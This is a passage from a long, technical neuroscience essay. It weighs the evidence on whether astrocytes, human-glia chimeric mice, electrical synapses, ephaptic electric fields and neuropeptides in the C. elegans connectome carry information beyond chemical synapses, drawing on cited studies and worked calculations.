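Electron microscopy gives a lower estimate. A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from a patient with epilepsy contained about 150 million synapses. A sphere 142.6 micrometres across has a volume of 0.0015 cubic millimetres, so at that density it would hold about 230,000 synapses.

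Even that may be too high for a typical cell. Dividing a common estimate of 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex among 4.8 to 7.8 billion astrocytes gives each only 18,000 to 29,000. Dividing the roughly 600 cubic centimetres of human cortical grey matter among the same number of astrocytes likewise gives each a small territory, 50 to 60 micrometres across, which is about the size Oberheim and colleagues measured in mice.

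It isn't clear why these measurements disagree. The human cells measured may have been unusually large, or human astrocytes may overlap far more than rodent ones do. The astrocyte counts could also be too high, but to explain the gap on their own they would have to be off by more than a factor of ten. Until someone reconciles the measurements, tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand synapses seems a safer range than two million.

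In the memory theory of Kozachkov and colleagues, storage capacity depends on the number of synapses per astrocyte. An astrocyte with a million synapses could serve a thousand fully connected neurons and store 4.8 million memories. One with 25,000 synapses could serve only about 160 such neurons and, by the same formula, store roughly 26,000 memories.

A synapse inside an astrocyte's territory may not touch the astrocyte. *Electron microscopy analysis of astrocyte-synapse interactions shows altered dynamics* found no contact at 54% of excitatory synapses in one part of the mouse hippocampus. The images were flat slices, which miss any contact above or below the plane, so the true share without contact is probably lower.

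Large territories also don't give the brain more places where astrocytes and synapses meet. If territories barely overlap, each synapse has at most one astrocyte, whatever the territories' size. Larger astrocytes would mean fewer of them, each able to combine signals from more synapses. Biologists have put human glia into mice to try to find out whether human astrocytes do this.

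## Do human glia make mice learn better?

Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman of the University of Rochester had noticed that human astrocytes grew much larger in a dish than rodent ones. They wanted to know whether the human cells would stay large inside a mouse, and how they would affect it. *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that mice with human glia learned better than other mice. This is good evidence that glia can affect learning, but much weaker evidence that human astrocytes do more computing.

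### Putting human cells into a mouse

The team used glial progenitor cells, immature cells that can become astrocytes or oligodendrocytes. According to *Astrocyte alterations in neurodegenerative pathologies and their modeling*, the cells came from human fetuses 17 to 22 weeks old. The team labelled the cells with a fluorescent protein and injected them into the forebrains of newborn mice with immune systems too weak to reject them. The resulting mice are called chimeras because they have cells from two species.

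Scientific American's *Human Brain Cells Make Mice Smart* reports that the team examined the brains at ages from two weeks to 20 months. The human cells had spread through the cortex and hippocampus, as *Human astrocytes* describes, and many had matured into astrocytes of human size and shape. They were connected to the mouse astrocytes by gap junctions, but the neurons were still the mouse's own. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* adds that the human cells contacted more synapses than mouse astrocytes do.

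Windrem and colleagues found in 2014 that a year after mice received grafts of human glial cells, most and often all of the glial progenitors in their forebrains were human. The human cells had kept dividing while the mouse progenitors dwindled. More of the human cells became oligodendrocytes in mice that lacked normal insulation around their axons, while more stayed immature in mice with normal insulation. A "human glial" mouse may therefore contain many human cells that aren't astrocytes.

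Calcium signals travelled three times as fast through the human cells as through the mouse's own. In slices of human cortex removed during surgery, Oberheim and colleagues had earlier measured waves moving at 36 micrometres per second, about four times the rodent speed. But human astrocytes are also wider, so much of the extra speed makes up for the extra distance. At these speeds, a wave would take about four seconds to cross a human astrocyte and six to cross a mouse one.

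### Stronger synapses and faster learning

The synapses of the grafted mice were stronger even before any training. When a synapse fired, the voltage in the receiving neuron rose faster and higher. LTP also required much less stimulation.

The mice then took four tests of learning.

| Test | What the mouse has to learn | Mice with human glia |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a sound | The sound comes with a shock | Learned after one pairing |
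| Fear of a place | The place comes with a shock | Learned after one pairing |
| Barnes maze | Which of many holes leads to a hiding place | Took about half as long, with fewer errors |
| Object location | A familiar object has moved | Recognised the change more reliably |

HuffPost's *Mouse-Human Brain Mashup Makes Mice Smarter, May Help Explain How We Evolved* (2013) reports that the fear lasted for three days, during which ordinary mice given the same treatment did not learn at all. KERA News (2013) gives the example of a maze route that a normal mouse might learn in four or five attempts and a grafted mouse in two.

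These effects are large. But if ordinary mice learned nothing in the fear test, the training was probably too weak for them, and a modest boost to their synapses might have been enough to make it work. Such a test is good for detecting a difference but not for measuring its size.

The most important control was a group of mice that received progenitor cells from other mice. Neither their LTP nor their learning improved, so something about the human cells mattered, and the surgery or the extra young cells can't explain the result. But human and mouse cells differ in many ways besides astrocyte size and the speed of calcium signals, and this control doesn't show which difference was responsible.

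### The role of TNF-alpha

Han and colleagues found that a likely cause was tumour necrosis factor alpha (TNF-alpha), a protein best known for its part in inflammation. Astrocytes can release it, and the grafted brains contained more of it. When the team counteracted it with drugs, the gains in LTP and learning disappeared.

*Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013) explains the proposed mechanism. TNF-alpha makes neurons move more AMPA receptors into the membrane at their synapses. These receptors open when glutamate binds to them, so having more of them gives each release of glutamate a larger effect on the receiving neuron. The neuron then more easily reaches the voltage at which NMDA receptors open and LTP begins.

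A small change of this kind can determine whether a lesson is learned. Suppose, for illustration, that a lesson activates ten synapses on a neuron, that each raises its voltage by 0.8 millivolts, and that LTP begins after a rise of 10 millivolts. The total rise is 8 millivolts, so nothing is learned. If TNF-alpha makes every synapse 30% stronger, the total becomes 10.4 millivolts and all ten synapses undergo LTP. The astrocytes have made learning possible without any information about the lesson. The neurons still determine which synapses change, because only active synapses undergo LTP.

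That contribution would take almost no computing power to simulate, like a dopamine level shared by a million synapses. A programmer could raise the starting weights and the learning rate once, or adjust them occasionally if the TNF-alpha level drifts.

But more TNF-alpha is not always better for learning. In *Molecular mechanism of tumour necrosis factor alpha regulates hypocretin (orexin) expression*, mice given repeated doses of 50 or 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight took longer to find a hidden platform in a pool. Lower doses did not have this effect. *Imbalance between TNFα and progranulin contributes to memory impairment and anxiety* reports that thalidomide, a drug that blocks the production of TNF-alpha, improved memory in sleep-deprived mice, whereas blocking TNF-alpha had the opposite effect in the chimeras. These results don't contradict each other, because these mice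 were in a very different state from Han's. They suggest that the effect depends on the amount of TNF-alpha and the condition of the brain.

### Later chimeras

No independent laboratory seems to have repeated the central experiment, in which mice with healthy human glia learned faster than both ungrafted mice and mice grafted with mouse glia. Most later work has used chimeras to study disease, usually by comparing mice given cells from patients with mice given cells from healthy people. These comparisons can show that human glia affect behaviour, but not that healthy human glia improve it.

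Windrem and colleagues took this approach in 2017 with cells derived from people with childhood-onset schizophrenia. *Progress in iPSC-Based Modeling of Psychiatric Disorders* (Hoffmann, Ziller and Spengler, 2019) reports that in chimera experiments of this kind, astrocytes and oligodendrocytes developed abnormally in the mouse brain. The 2017 work came from the same group as the 2013 experiment, so it isn't an independent check on the group's methods.

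Other groups have confirmed some of these findings. *Human iPSC-derived astrocytes transplanted into the mouse brain undergo morphological changes* shows dye passing from a human astrocyte into the surrounding mouse cells, so the two kinds of cell connect. Chen, Qian and colleagues found that mice had trouble moving if their grafted astrocytes came from people with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles.

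*Astrocytes derived from ASD patients alter behavior and destabilize neuronal activity*, a 2021 study from Cornell by Allen, Huang and colleagues, provides the closest independent evidence on memory. They grew astrocytes from nine autistic people and nine others, and grafted them into newborn mice. More than 90% of the human cells they checked in the adult brains were astrocytes, so oligodendrocytes and immature cells are unlikely to explain the results. The astrocytes from autistic donors impaired memory and LTP and made the mice behave repetitively. These astrocytes also had exaggerated calcium responses, and when the team altered their IP3 receptors, the memory problem did not develop.

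This ties a change in learning to calcium signals inside the grafted astrocytes, which Han's experiment did not do. It still doesn't show that the signals carried information about what the mice were learning, because an astrocyte with too much calcium might simply release too much of some substance.

In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, Jäntti, Oksanen and colleagues (2022) tested chimeric mice in Finland over a much longer period. Some mice received human glia with a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease, and others received the same cells without the mutation. At 16 months, the mice with mutant cells had better spatial memory, which surprised the team. After the team removed the hidden platform from a pool, both males and females with mutant cells spent more time searching where it had been (p = 0.02 and 0.03, with 8 to 11 mice per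 group).

The males with the mutation learned better even though fewer human cells had taken hold in them, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more human glia make a better learner. But the mutation changed other things, including the amount of a soluble protein fragment linked to memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. The cells in these mice also differed from the ones Allen and colleagues used. In the part of the hippocampus that Jäntti and colleagues examined, about 80% of the human cells were immature, and few of the rest were clearly astrocytes.

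### Changes in temperament or development

A mouse can do better on a memory test without having a better memory. Researchers usually measure fear by how long a mouse freezes, so an anxious mouse may seem to remember a shock well. A mouse that is more eager to escape may finish a maze faster. The object-location test is less prone to this problem because it doesn't involve shocks or escape, although a more curious mouse might still do better. Goldman's team also said that the grafted mice behaved normally and socialised with other mice.

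Jäntti and colleagues tested temperament more directly in a second set of mice, comparing healthy human glia with an injection of salt water. The groups did not differ in a standard maze test of anxiety. The team also put the mice in water they couldn't get out of. In the last four minutes of that test, males with human glia floated without swimming for an average of 63 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for males without them. Judging from the statistics, the test included only about a dozen males, and the females showed no clear difference. In an unfamiliar arena, human glia made males settle down more slowly and females faster.

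So human glia can alter how a mouse copes with stress, which makes temperament a serious rival explanation. But the direction of the change doesn't fit that explanation well. In the first set of mice, the males with mutant cells floated for longer yet did better in the water maze, so mice that struggle more evidently don't always learn faster.

Changes in development are harder to rule out. Han's mice had human glia from birth, while their brains were still forming connections, and grafted mouse cells might not have influenced those connections in the same way. The TNF-alpha result is evidence against altered wiring being the whole explanation, because a drug that lowers TNF-alpha in an adult shouldn't undo connections that formed months earlier. But it doesn't rule out a change in temperament, because thalidomide reduced anxiety-like behaviour in the sleep-deprived mice as well as improving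 their memory.

The remaining possibility is that human astrocytes process more information, perhaps because each one combines signals from more synapses. Jorge Colombo, a neuroanatomist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that networks of astrocytes might group neurons and synapses into working units. He also pointed out that when surgeons transplant cells to treat Parkinson's disease, substances released by the cells can help even if the cells never form working connections. None of Han's controls tests whether the human astrocytes processed information. The TNF-alpha result can be explained without assuming that they did, but astrocytes could also use TNF-alpha to send precise messages, which blocking it would stop too.

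### An experiment that could decide

The constant-supply test suggested earlier for glutamate would also help to separate these explanations. Researchers could delete the TNF-alpha gene from human progenitor cells before grafting them, then supply TNF-alpha at a constant rate, matched to the level in ordinary chimeras. A fourth group would have mouse glia and the same constant supply.

| Mice | A steady level is enough | The timing or location of release matters | Human glia also contribute something else |
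|---|---|---|---|
| Human glia | Fast learning | Fast learning | Fast learning |
| Human glia without the TNF-alpha gene | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| The same, with a constant supply | Fast learning | Normal | Fast learning |
| Mouse glia with a constant supply | Fast learning | Normal | Normal |

If the first column is right, a simulation could replace the human astrocytes' contribution with a constant. The second column would most interest anyone estimating computing power, because the astrocytes would then have to control when or where they release TNF-alpha.

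The experiment should also include grafts in adult mice, to separate what the cells do from how they shape a growing brain. Such grafts may be feasible. Vieira, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Young glial progenitor cells competitively replace aged and diseased human glia*, found that young human glia could replace older human glia in adult chimeras, though this result may not extend to replacing a mouse's own glia.

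Researchers could also test whether faster learning makes the chimeras forget sooner. In the simple model of memory described earlier, a million synapses that each have a 1% chance of being reset by a new lesson can hold a memory through about 230 further lessons. Doubling that chance makes each new memory twice as strong, but the memory then lasts through only about 150. If human glia just make synapses easier to change, chimeras should learn each lesson faster and, after enough lessons, forget the early ones sooner. This prediction assumes that the synapses already change more readily than is best for long-term memory, and it might not hold for synapses with slow hidden variables. If the chimeras learned faster and also remembered more of their early lessons, easier changes to synapses would be a poor explanation on their own.

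## Do electrical synapses and electric fields carry information?

Neurons can affect each other electrically without releasing a chemical, either through electrical synapses or through electric fields (ephaptic coupling). There is good evidence that electrical synapses carry useful signals, especially in the retina. Fields clearly alter spike timing in parts of the cerebellum, but researchers still dispute whether they do anything important in the healthy cortex.

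### How current crosses an electrical synapse

Gap junctions between neurons have the same two-part channels as those between astrocytes, but are usually built from a different connexin. Humans have 21 kinds of connexin, according to *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse* (Ransey, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Neurons mainly use connexin 36, and astrocytes mainly use connexin 43. These two don't fit together, which helps keep the networks of neurons and astrocytes separate.

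The current through an electrical synapse depends on the difference in voltage between the two neurons:

current into neuron 2 = g × (V₁ − V₂)

Here g is the conductance, or how easily current passes through the junction. Current starts to flow almost at once, and it reverses if neuron 2 has the higher voltage. Some junctions pass current more easily in one direction, including one that Ransey and colleagues took from white perch, a fish.

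Neuron 2 also leaks current through the rest of its membrane. If G is the conductance of that leak, then once the voltages settle,

change in V₂ = g ÷ (g + G) × change in V₁

Suppose g is a tenth of G. A rise of 10 millivolts in neuron 1 then raises neuron 2 by about 0.9 millivolts. If neuron 2's leak halves, the same rise in neuron 1 raises it by about 1.7 millivolts, even though the junction hasn't changed. *Function and Plasticity of Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain* (2022) reviews ways the membrane around a junction can alter the strength of the connection like this.

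An electrical synapse can also make a neuron less likely to fire. If only one of the two connected neurons receives an input, some of the current drains into its resting neighbour. If both receive the same input at the same time, their voltages rise together and no current flows between them. The neurons are therefore more likely to fire when an input reaches both at once than when it reaches only one.

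### Where they are and how they change

Mammals have electrical synapses, made mostly of the protein connexin 36, though biologists used to believe that only invertebrates and simpler vertebrates had them. *The Roles of Calmodulin and CaMKII in Cx36 Plasticity* (2021) lists many places where rodent neurons make connexin 36, including the retina, the olfactory bulb, part of the hippocampus, and the inferior olive, a brainstem structure that sends signals to the cerebellum. Electrical synapses often join inhibitory neurons of the same type. Some sit beside a chemical synapse, so a single contact between two neurons transmits signals both electrically and chemically.

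The number of electrical synapses is much less certain. *Detecting Early Cognitive Decline in Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) describes them as widespread in the mammalian brain but fewer than chemical synapses, and gives no count. The usual test for them is to change the voltage of one neuron and see whether a second one responds. *In vivo evidence for the involvement of the carboxy terminal domain* (2010) points out that this test can miss a neuron's electrical synapses if the second neuron is of a different type, because the first may have many with its own type and none with the one tested.

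Dopamine changes the strength of electrical synapses, as in the retina at dawn, and *Activity-dependent plasticity of electrical synapses* (2016) describes growing evidence that ongoing activity does too. NMDA receptors start many of the changes at chemical synapses, and drugs that block them can also stop electrical synapses from strengthening. Electrical synapses may therefore take part in learning, although this evidence doesn't show what an animal would fail to learn if their strength stayed fixed.

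### Moving and approaching objects

The retina has the clearest examples of electrical synapses carrying useful information. Its neurons take time to respond to light, so by the time one signals the edge of a moving object, the edge has moved on. The retina would therefore misjudge the position of fast objects more than slow ones. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, an edge crossing the retina at 0.5 millimetres per second would be 25 micrometres further along, and one moving at 2 millimetres per second would be 100 micrometres further along.

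Trenholm and colleagues found in 2013 that a network of electrically coupled neurons in the mouse retina registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed. Neurons that the edge has already reached pass current to neurons just ahead of it, which then need less input of their own to fire and so respond sooner.

A similar effect may help mice escape from predators. Some neurons in the mouse retina respond strongly to a dark shape that grows as it approaches, but each one covers only about 10 degrees of the visual field. The shape soon spreads beyond that, and a neuron further out detects only an edge sliding sideways, which normally hardly excites it. *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals* (2026) reports that current from the first neurons primes their neighbours to respond, and that this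 supports escape behaviour. The current signals that the edge belongs to an approaching object, which the outer neuron couldn't detect from its own part of the image.

Outside the retina, much of the evidence comes from removing or adding connections. Mice without connexin 36 have abnormal daily rhythms, poor coordination, and trouble with motor learning and memory. This shows that the connexin matters, but these mice lack it in many places, so it is hard to tell which missing synapses cause which problem.

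Ransey and colleagues instead added electrical synapses to living animals. In earlier experiments on worms, adding ordinary connexin 36 to two sensory neurons of the same type had disrupted their response to smells, probably because it joined neurons that should have stayed separate. The team therefore redesigned two fish connexins to join to each other but not to themselves or to the main connexins in the mammalian brain. Putting one in each of two types of neuron creates connections only between the two types. In worms and mice, the new synapses strengthened communication in the chosen circuits and changed behaviour. An electrical synapse in the right place can therefore change what a circuit does, although engineered synapses may be much stronger or weaker than natural ones.

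### Why neurons might fire together

Electrical synapses also help inhibitory neurons fire in time with each other. This could be a sign of simple signaling, because a group of neurons that always fires together can send fewer distinct messages than the same neurons firing separately. Carlsmith cites Marblestone's comment that the coupling is sometimes so fast that modellers treat the joined neurons as one.

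But coupled neurons don't always fire together. *Computational models of neurotransmission at cerebellar synapses* (2022) describes experiments and models of Golgi cells, inhibitory neurons in the cerebellum. Gap junctions help these cells keep to a shared slow rhythm, but inputs that arrive at different times can quickly disrupt it, so the cells' synchrony depends partly on their inputs.

Fakharian, Taeckens and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum*, looked for a benefit of synchrony in marmosets. They recorded 734 probable inhibitory interneurons and 154 of the large Purkinje cells they inhibit while the animals moved their eyes to visual targets. The team couldn't see the gap junctions, so it inferred the coupling from the spikes, grouping neurons together if a spike in one changed the chance of a spike in another within 3 milliseconds.

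Half a millisecond after an interneuron fired, the firing rate of a neighbour in its group rose by about 5 spikes per second. Even if the rise lasted a full millisecond, the neighbour would fire only one extra spike for every 200 spikes from the first interneuron.

Small differences in timing still affected the Purkinje cells. A spike from an interneuron suppresses a Purkinje cell, then briefly makes it more likely to fire. When two interneurons fired within a millisecond of each other, their effects added up to a deep suppression followed by a rebound, but when they fired 2 to 4 milliseconds apart, their effects partly cancelled. Coupling between the interneurons made them fire within a millisecond of each other more often than chance would predict.

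Fakharian and colleagues also found that the number of nearly simultaneous spikes was a constant multiple of the number expected by chance. Herzfeld and colleagues had instead proposed that the surplus over chance is constant. To see the difference, suppose that two neurons fire at the same rate, and that at 50 spikes per second they fire in the same millisecond 20% more often than expected by chance.

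| Spikes per second in each neuron | Coincidences per second by chance | If the ratio is constant | If the surplus is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 48 | 40.5 |

If the ratio is constant, coupling has its largest effect when the neurons fire fastest. But the firing rates then already determine roughly how many spikes will coincide, which limits what synchrony can convey on its own. In that case, synchrony makes the signal in the firing rates more effective instead of adding a separate one. The ratio was the same during eye movements as over the whole recording. The team didn't block the gap junctions, so it is unclear how much worse the eye movements would be without them.

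### Fields between neighbouring cells

Purkinje cells also fire together, but through electric fields. Han and colleagues reported in 2018 that a surprisingly large share of neighbouring Purkinje cells in awake mice fired within a millisecond of each other. This synchrony didn't require chemical or electrical synapses, because the field from a single cell was strong enough to open sodium channels in the axon of the cell beside it.

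The marmoset recordings fit this finding. After one Purkinje cell fired, the firing rate of a neighbour in its group rose by about 26 spikes per second, five times the effect that Fakharian and colleagues attributed to gap junctions between interneurons. Purkinje cells fire at unusually regular intervals, and a spike triggered by the field also restarted the neighbour's interval, so one spike could shift the timing of several later ones.

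This kind of coupling seems to need special conditions. *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons* (2026) describes a model of two Purkinje cells that synchronised only if their sodium channels were clustered near the start of the axon, as they are in real cells. When the channels were spread evenly, the cells produced no field outside themselves. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (2026) tested distances of 10, 5 and 1 micrometres between the starts of the two axons, and found that the cells synchronised only if they were close enough. The modellers had to bend the axons towards each other to get them that close. Few neurons in the cortex are likely to meet all these conditions.

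Electric fields can also inhibit neurons. Basket cells, a type of inhibitory interneuron in the cerebellum, wrap the start of a Purkinje cell's axon in a dense structure called a pinceau. The pinceau has few synapses, which long puzzled anatomists. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025) explains that the wrapping confines the current around the axon, which makes the Purkinje cell more sensitive to it. In the experiments reported in *Basket to Purkinje Cell Inhibitory Ephaptic Coupling Is Abolished in Episodic Ataxia* (2023), the field briefly reduced Purkinje cell firing by an average of 15%, even when a drug blocked ordinary inhibition. The marmosets' Purkinje cells showed the same two-stage inhibition, with a strong suppression 0.4 milliseconds after an interneuron fired and a weaker one, probably from the chemical synapse, a millisecond later.

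### Weak fields in slices of tissue

In the cortex and hippocampus, the electric field at any point is weak and comes from many neurons at once. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* (2020) cites an experiment in which applied fields began to affect activity in slices of cortex at 0.5 volts per metre. At that strength, the voltage outside a neuron one millimetre long would differ by only half a millivolt between its ends.

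In 2011, Anastassiou and colleagues measured how an electric field affects single neurons. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes their recordings from up to 12 neurons at once in slices of cortex. The field changed the neurons' voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, about 3% of the 15-millivolt rise that a resting neuron needs to fire. Yet the neurons' spikes tended to synchronize with the field, especially when it fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

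A weak field can do this because it only has to shift the timing of a neuron's firing. If a neuron's voltage is climbing towards the threshold at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, an extra 0.5 millivolts from the field makes it fire 5 milliseconds sooner. If the voltage is climbing ten times as fast, the neuron fires only half a millisecond sooner. Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT News that many neurons in the cortex "spend a lot of time wavering on verge of spiking", and found it hard to imagine that evolution hadn't exploited this.

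An electric field may also affect some types of neuron in a circuit more than others. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026), by an advocate of the idea, describes experiments on rodent and human cortex in which excitatory neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while two types of inhibitory neuron mostly followed fast ones.

Chiang and colleagues produced the most striking evidence in 2019, using slices of mouse hippocampus. Slow waves of activity can travel through such a slice at about 0.1 metres per second. The team cut a slice in two, which severed every synapse between the halves, and put the pieces close together again. The waves still crossed the cut, but they stopped crossing when the team applied an opposing field to cancel the tissue's own electric field. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* (2022) reported that,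 in six slices, waves too weak to make neurons fire could also cross a complete cut at about the same speed.

These experiments show that electric fields can carry activity between neurons with no other connection, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary thinking. The hippocampus is particularly suited to this effect because its main neurons lie in parallel, so their fields add up. According to *Fields or firings?* (2023), Chiang's team was cautious about extending the result to the cortex, although it later did related work in anaesthetised rats.

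Slices are also unusually quiet. Anastassiou and Koch argued in 2015 that neurons in a living brain constantly receive hundreds of synaptic currents, which might mask an effect of less than half a millivolt. Anastassiou had led the 2011 experiment, but he and Koch still considered the function of these fields in the healthy brain the biggest open question about them. Zador told Open Philanthropy that fields are very unlikely to be important to the brain's information processing. Shifman and Lewis (*Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects*, 2017) say neuroscientists generally assume the effect is negligible outside a few well-described circuits because it is so diffuse.

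### Do fields organise memories?

The boldest claim about electric fields in living animals is that they hold together the groups of neurons that store a memory. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) tested this by reanalysing recordings from two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw a target in one of six positions, remembered the position for three quarters of a second, and then looked towards it. Electrodes in two connected areas of the cortex recorded local field potentials, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. Pinotsis and Miller used a model to calculate the electric field and did not alter the field itself.

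Pinotsis and Miller first compared two models of the recordings, one with field effects and one without. The model with field effects fitted better for four of the six positions in one area, but for only two in the other. They think it failed elsewhere because it exaggerated large fluctuations.

Pinotsis and Miller's second test used Granger causality, a statistical method normally used to check whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. Fields act almost instantly, so they used position instead of time, treating the electrodes as a row and checking whether the field at earlier positions helped predict neural activity at the next one. In a typical case, the score was 7.83 for the field predicting activity and 0.04 for activity predicting the field. They concluded that the field drives the neurons.

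The difference between the scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field at one point reflects activity all around it. Imagine a field that has no effect on neurons at all. At each electrode, it simply equals the average activity at that electrode and its two neighbours. If A is the activity and F the field, then at the third electrode

F₃ = (A₂ + A₃ + A₄) ÷ 3

Anyone who knows F₃, A₂ and A₃ can work out the activity at the fourth electrode exactly, because A₄ = 3F₃ − A₂ − A₃. Predicting the field at the fourth electrode is harder, because that field also depends on the unknown activity at the fifth. The test would therefore favour the field even though the field does nothing.

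Pinotsis and Miller also took the neural activity in this test from the model without field effects, to avoid assuming their conclusion. That model was fitted to real recordings, so it might still contain traces of a field's influence. But a high score is hard to interpret as proof of that influence when the model doesn't have it built in.

They add that the field varied less between trials than the neural activity did, and they think this makes it well suited to guiding the neurons. But averages are normally steadier than their parts. If 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently, their average varies only a hundredth as much as a single neuron does, whether or not it guides anything.

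In July 2026, the pair extended the work to individual trials instead of averages, according to MIT News' *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment*. They again found a much stronger influence from the field to the neurons than the reverse, and the estimated influence was larger when the recordings varied more. They used the earlier data, calculated the field from the recordings and relied on Granger causality again, so the result adds detail but is not an independent test.

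A better test would be to cancel the field in a living animal, as Chiang and colleagues did in a brain slice, and see whether the animal still remembered the target. If an opposing field impaired memory when it was timed to cancel the natural one, but not when it was equally strong and mistimed, that would be strong evidence that the natural field contributes to memory. Pinotsis and Miller argue that fields are easier to manipulate than individual connections, and hope that doctors will one day use them to treat faulty circuits.

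## Does a wiring diagram predict how a nervous system behaves?

If signals outside synapses matter much, a simulation built from synapses alone should make recognisable errors. It should miss some neurons' responses to others that have no wired route to them, and it should miss differences in how the same wiring behaves in a hungry animal and a fed one. The crab's stomach circuit does behave differently as its chemical conditions change, but it has only about thirty neurons. Biologists have now mapped the synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the fruit fly's brain, so they can test such simulations on a much larger scale.

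### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues made the most direct test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons become active when a pulse of light hits them and glow more brightly when their calcium rises. In each worm, they stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, watched the others for 30 seconds, and then moved on to the next. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

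Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, as the wiring would suggest. But many directly connected pairs reliably failed to respond, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had hardly any wired route to them.

The team simulated the whole network to get exact predictions from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used gene activity to infer whether it excites or inhibits. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The score was below 0. They then fitted the strength and sign of each existing connection to the recordings, and the score improved but was still poor.

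The team also tested 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and of chemicals such as dopamine. If these signals were the main thing the simulation lacked, the wiring should have predicted the mutants' responses well. It predicted their responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly. Leaving out these signals therefore seems to explain only part of the simulation's failure. However, the mutation may not block every chemical signal, and averages from 18 worms are noisier than averages from the 113 normal worms.

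Some neurons do signal to each other without synapses, though. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it activated several other types of neuron, including ADL, the pheromone sensor described earlier. These neurons make receptors for RID's peptides, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs that responded in normal worms but reliably didn't in mutants. That is only 4% of the 1,310 reliable pairs, but probably an underestimate, because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses.

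The responses in these 53 pairs were about as fast as the others, so peptides in the worm can act within seconds as well as over minutes. Randi and colleagues caution that this speed may depend on the worm's small size, because peptides have much further to drift in a mammal's brain.

### A map of the worm's peptides

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped which neurons could communicate through peptides. They counted a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another makes a receptor that the peptide activates at low concentrations, and the peptide could plausibly travel between them. The short-range version of the map requires the two neurons to have branches in the same bundle of nerve fibres, while the mid-range version only requires branches in the same part of the body.

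The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way connections. Multiplying this by the density of each network gives the approximate numbers below.

| Network | Share of possible connections | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Dopamine and similar chemicals | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| Neuropeptides, short range | 34% | 31,000 |
| Neuropeptides, mid range | 44% | 40,000 |

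Even the short-range peptide network has over 13 times as many connections as the synaptic one. It also reaches neurons that the synaptic network doesn't. The CAN neurons, which the worm can't survive without, have no chemical synapses but exchange peptides with much of the nervous system.

These are possible connections rather than measured signals. Still, there is good evidence that peptides travel some distance. Of 23 receptors with a single known peptide, 21 appear in at least one neuron that doesn't touch any neuron making that peptide. If the receptors in those neurons have a function, the peptide must drift to them.

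A third of all pairs of neurons could communicate by peptide, but only 6% of the pairs that Randi and colleagues tested responded reliably to any kind of signal. Most peptide connections therefore don't seem to produce a strong, immediate response. They may still change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, an effect that experiments stimulating one neuron at a time could easily miss.

### The same wiring with better strengths

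Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton later got much better predictions from the worm's wiring. Leifer's laboratory had also produced the signal atlas, and the new model used the same recordings. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a neuron's activity at each step depends on a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons connected to it:

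next activity of neuron i = Σ wᵢⱼ × activity of neuron j + stimulation + noise

The weight wᵢⱼ is zero unless the wiring diagram has a synapse from j to i. The team fitted the other weights to recordings from some worms and tested the model on different worms. The correlation between the model's predictions and the measured responses was 92% of the correlation between the average responses in two groups of worms. For example, if the two groups had a correlation of 0.5, the model's would be 0.46.

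The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through other neurons. It did much worse with a scrambled wiring diagram, so the real pattern of connections matters. Adding connections that aren't in the diagram didn't improve the model's predictions.

This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring constrains its activity, but it doesn't show that signals always travel along the wires. Suppose that stimulating neuron A by 10 units raises B by 5, and that B then raises C by 2. A peptide from A raises C by another 3. A model without peptides could still get the correct total of 5 by making the connection from B to C two and a half times as strong. It would then predict too large a response in C when an experimenter stimulates B directly, so recordings of that pair could reveal the error. But real neurons have many routes between them, so a model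 could compensate for a missing peptide by adjusting many different connections, which makes the error harder to find.

Differences between worms could also hide signals missing from the model. If a peptide strengthens a response in some worms and not others, the response becomes less reproducible, and the 92% score doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict it. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), Creamer similarly suggests that wireless signals may be very important for particular connections even if they account for only a small part of the total.

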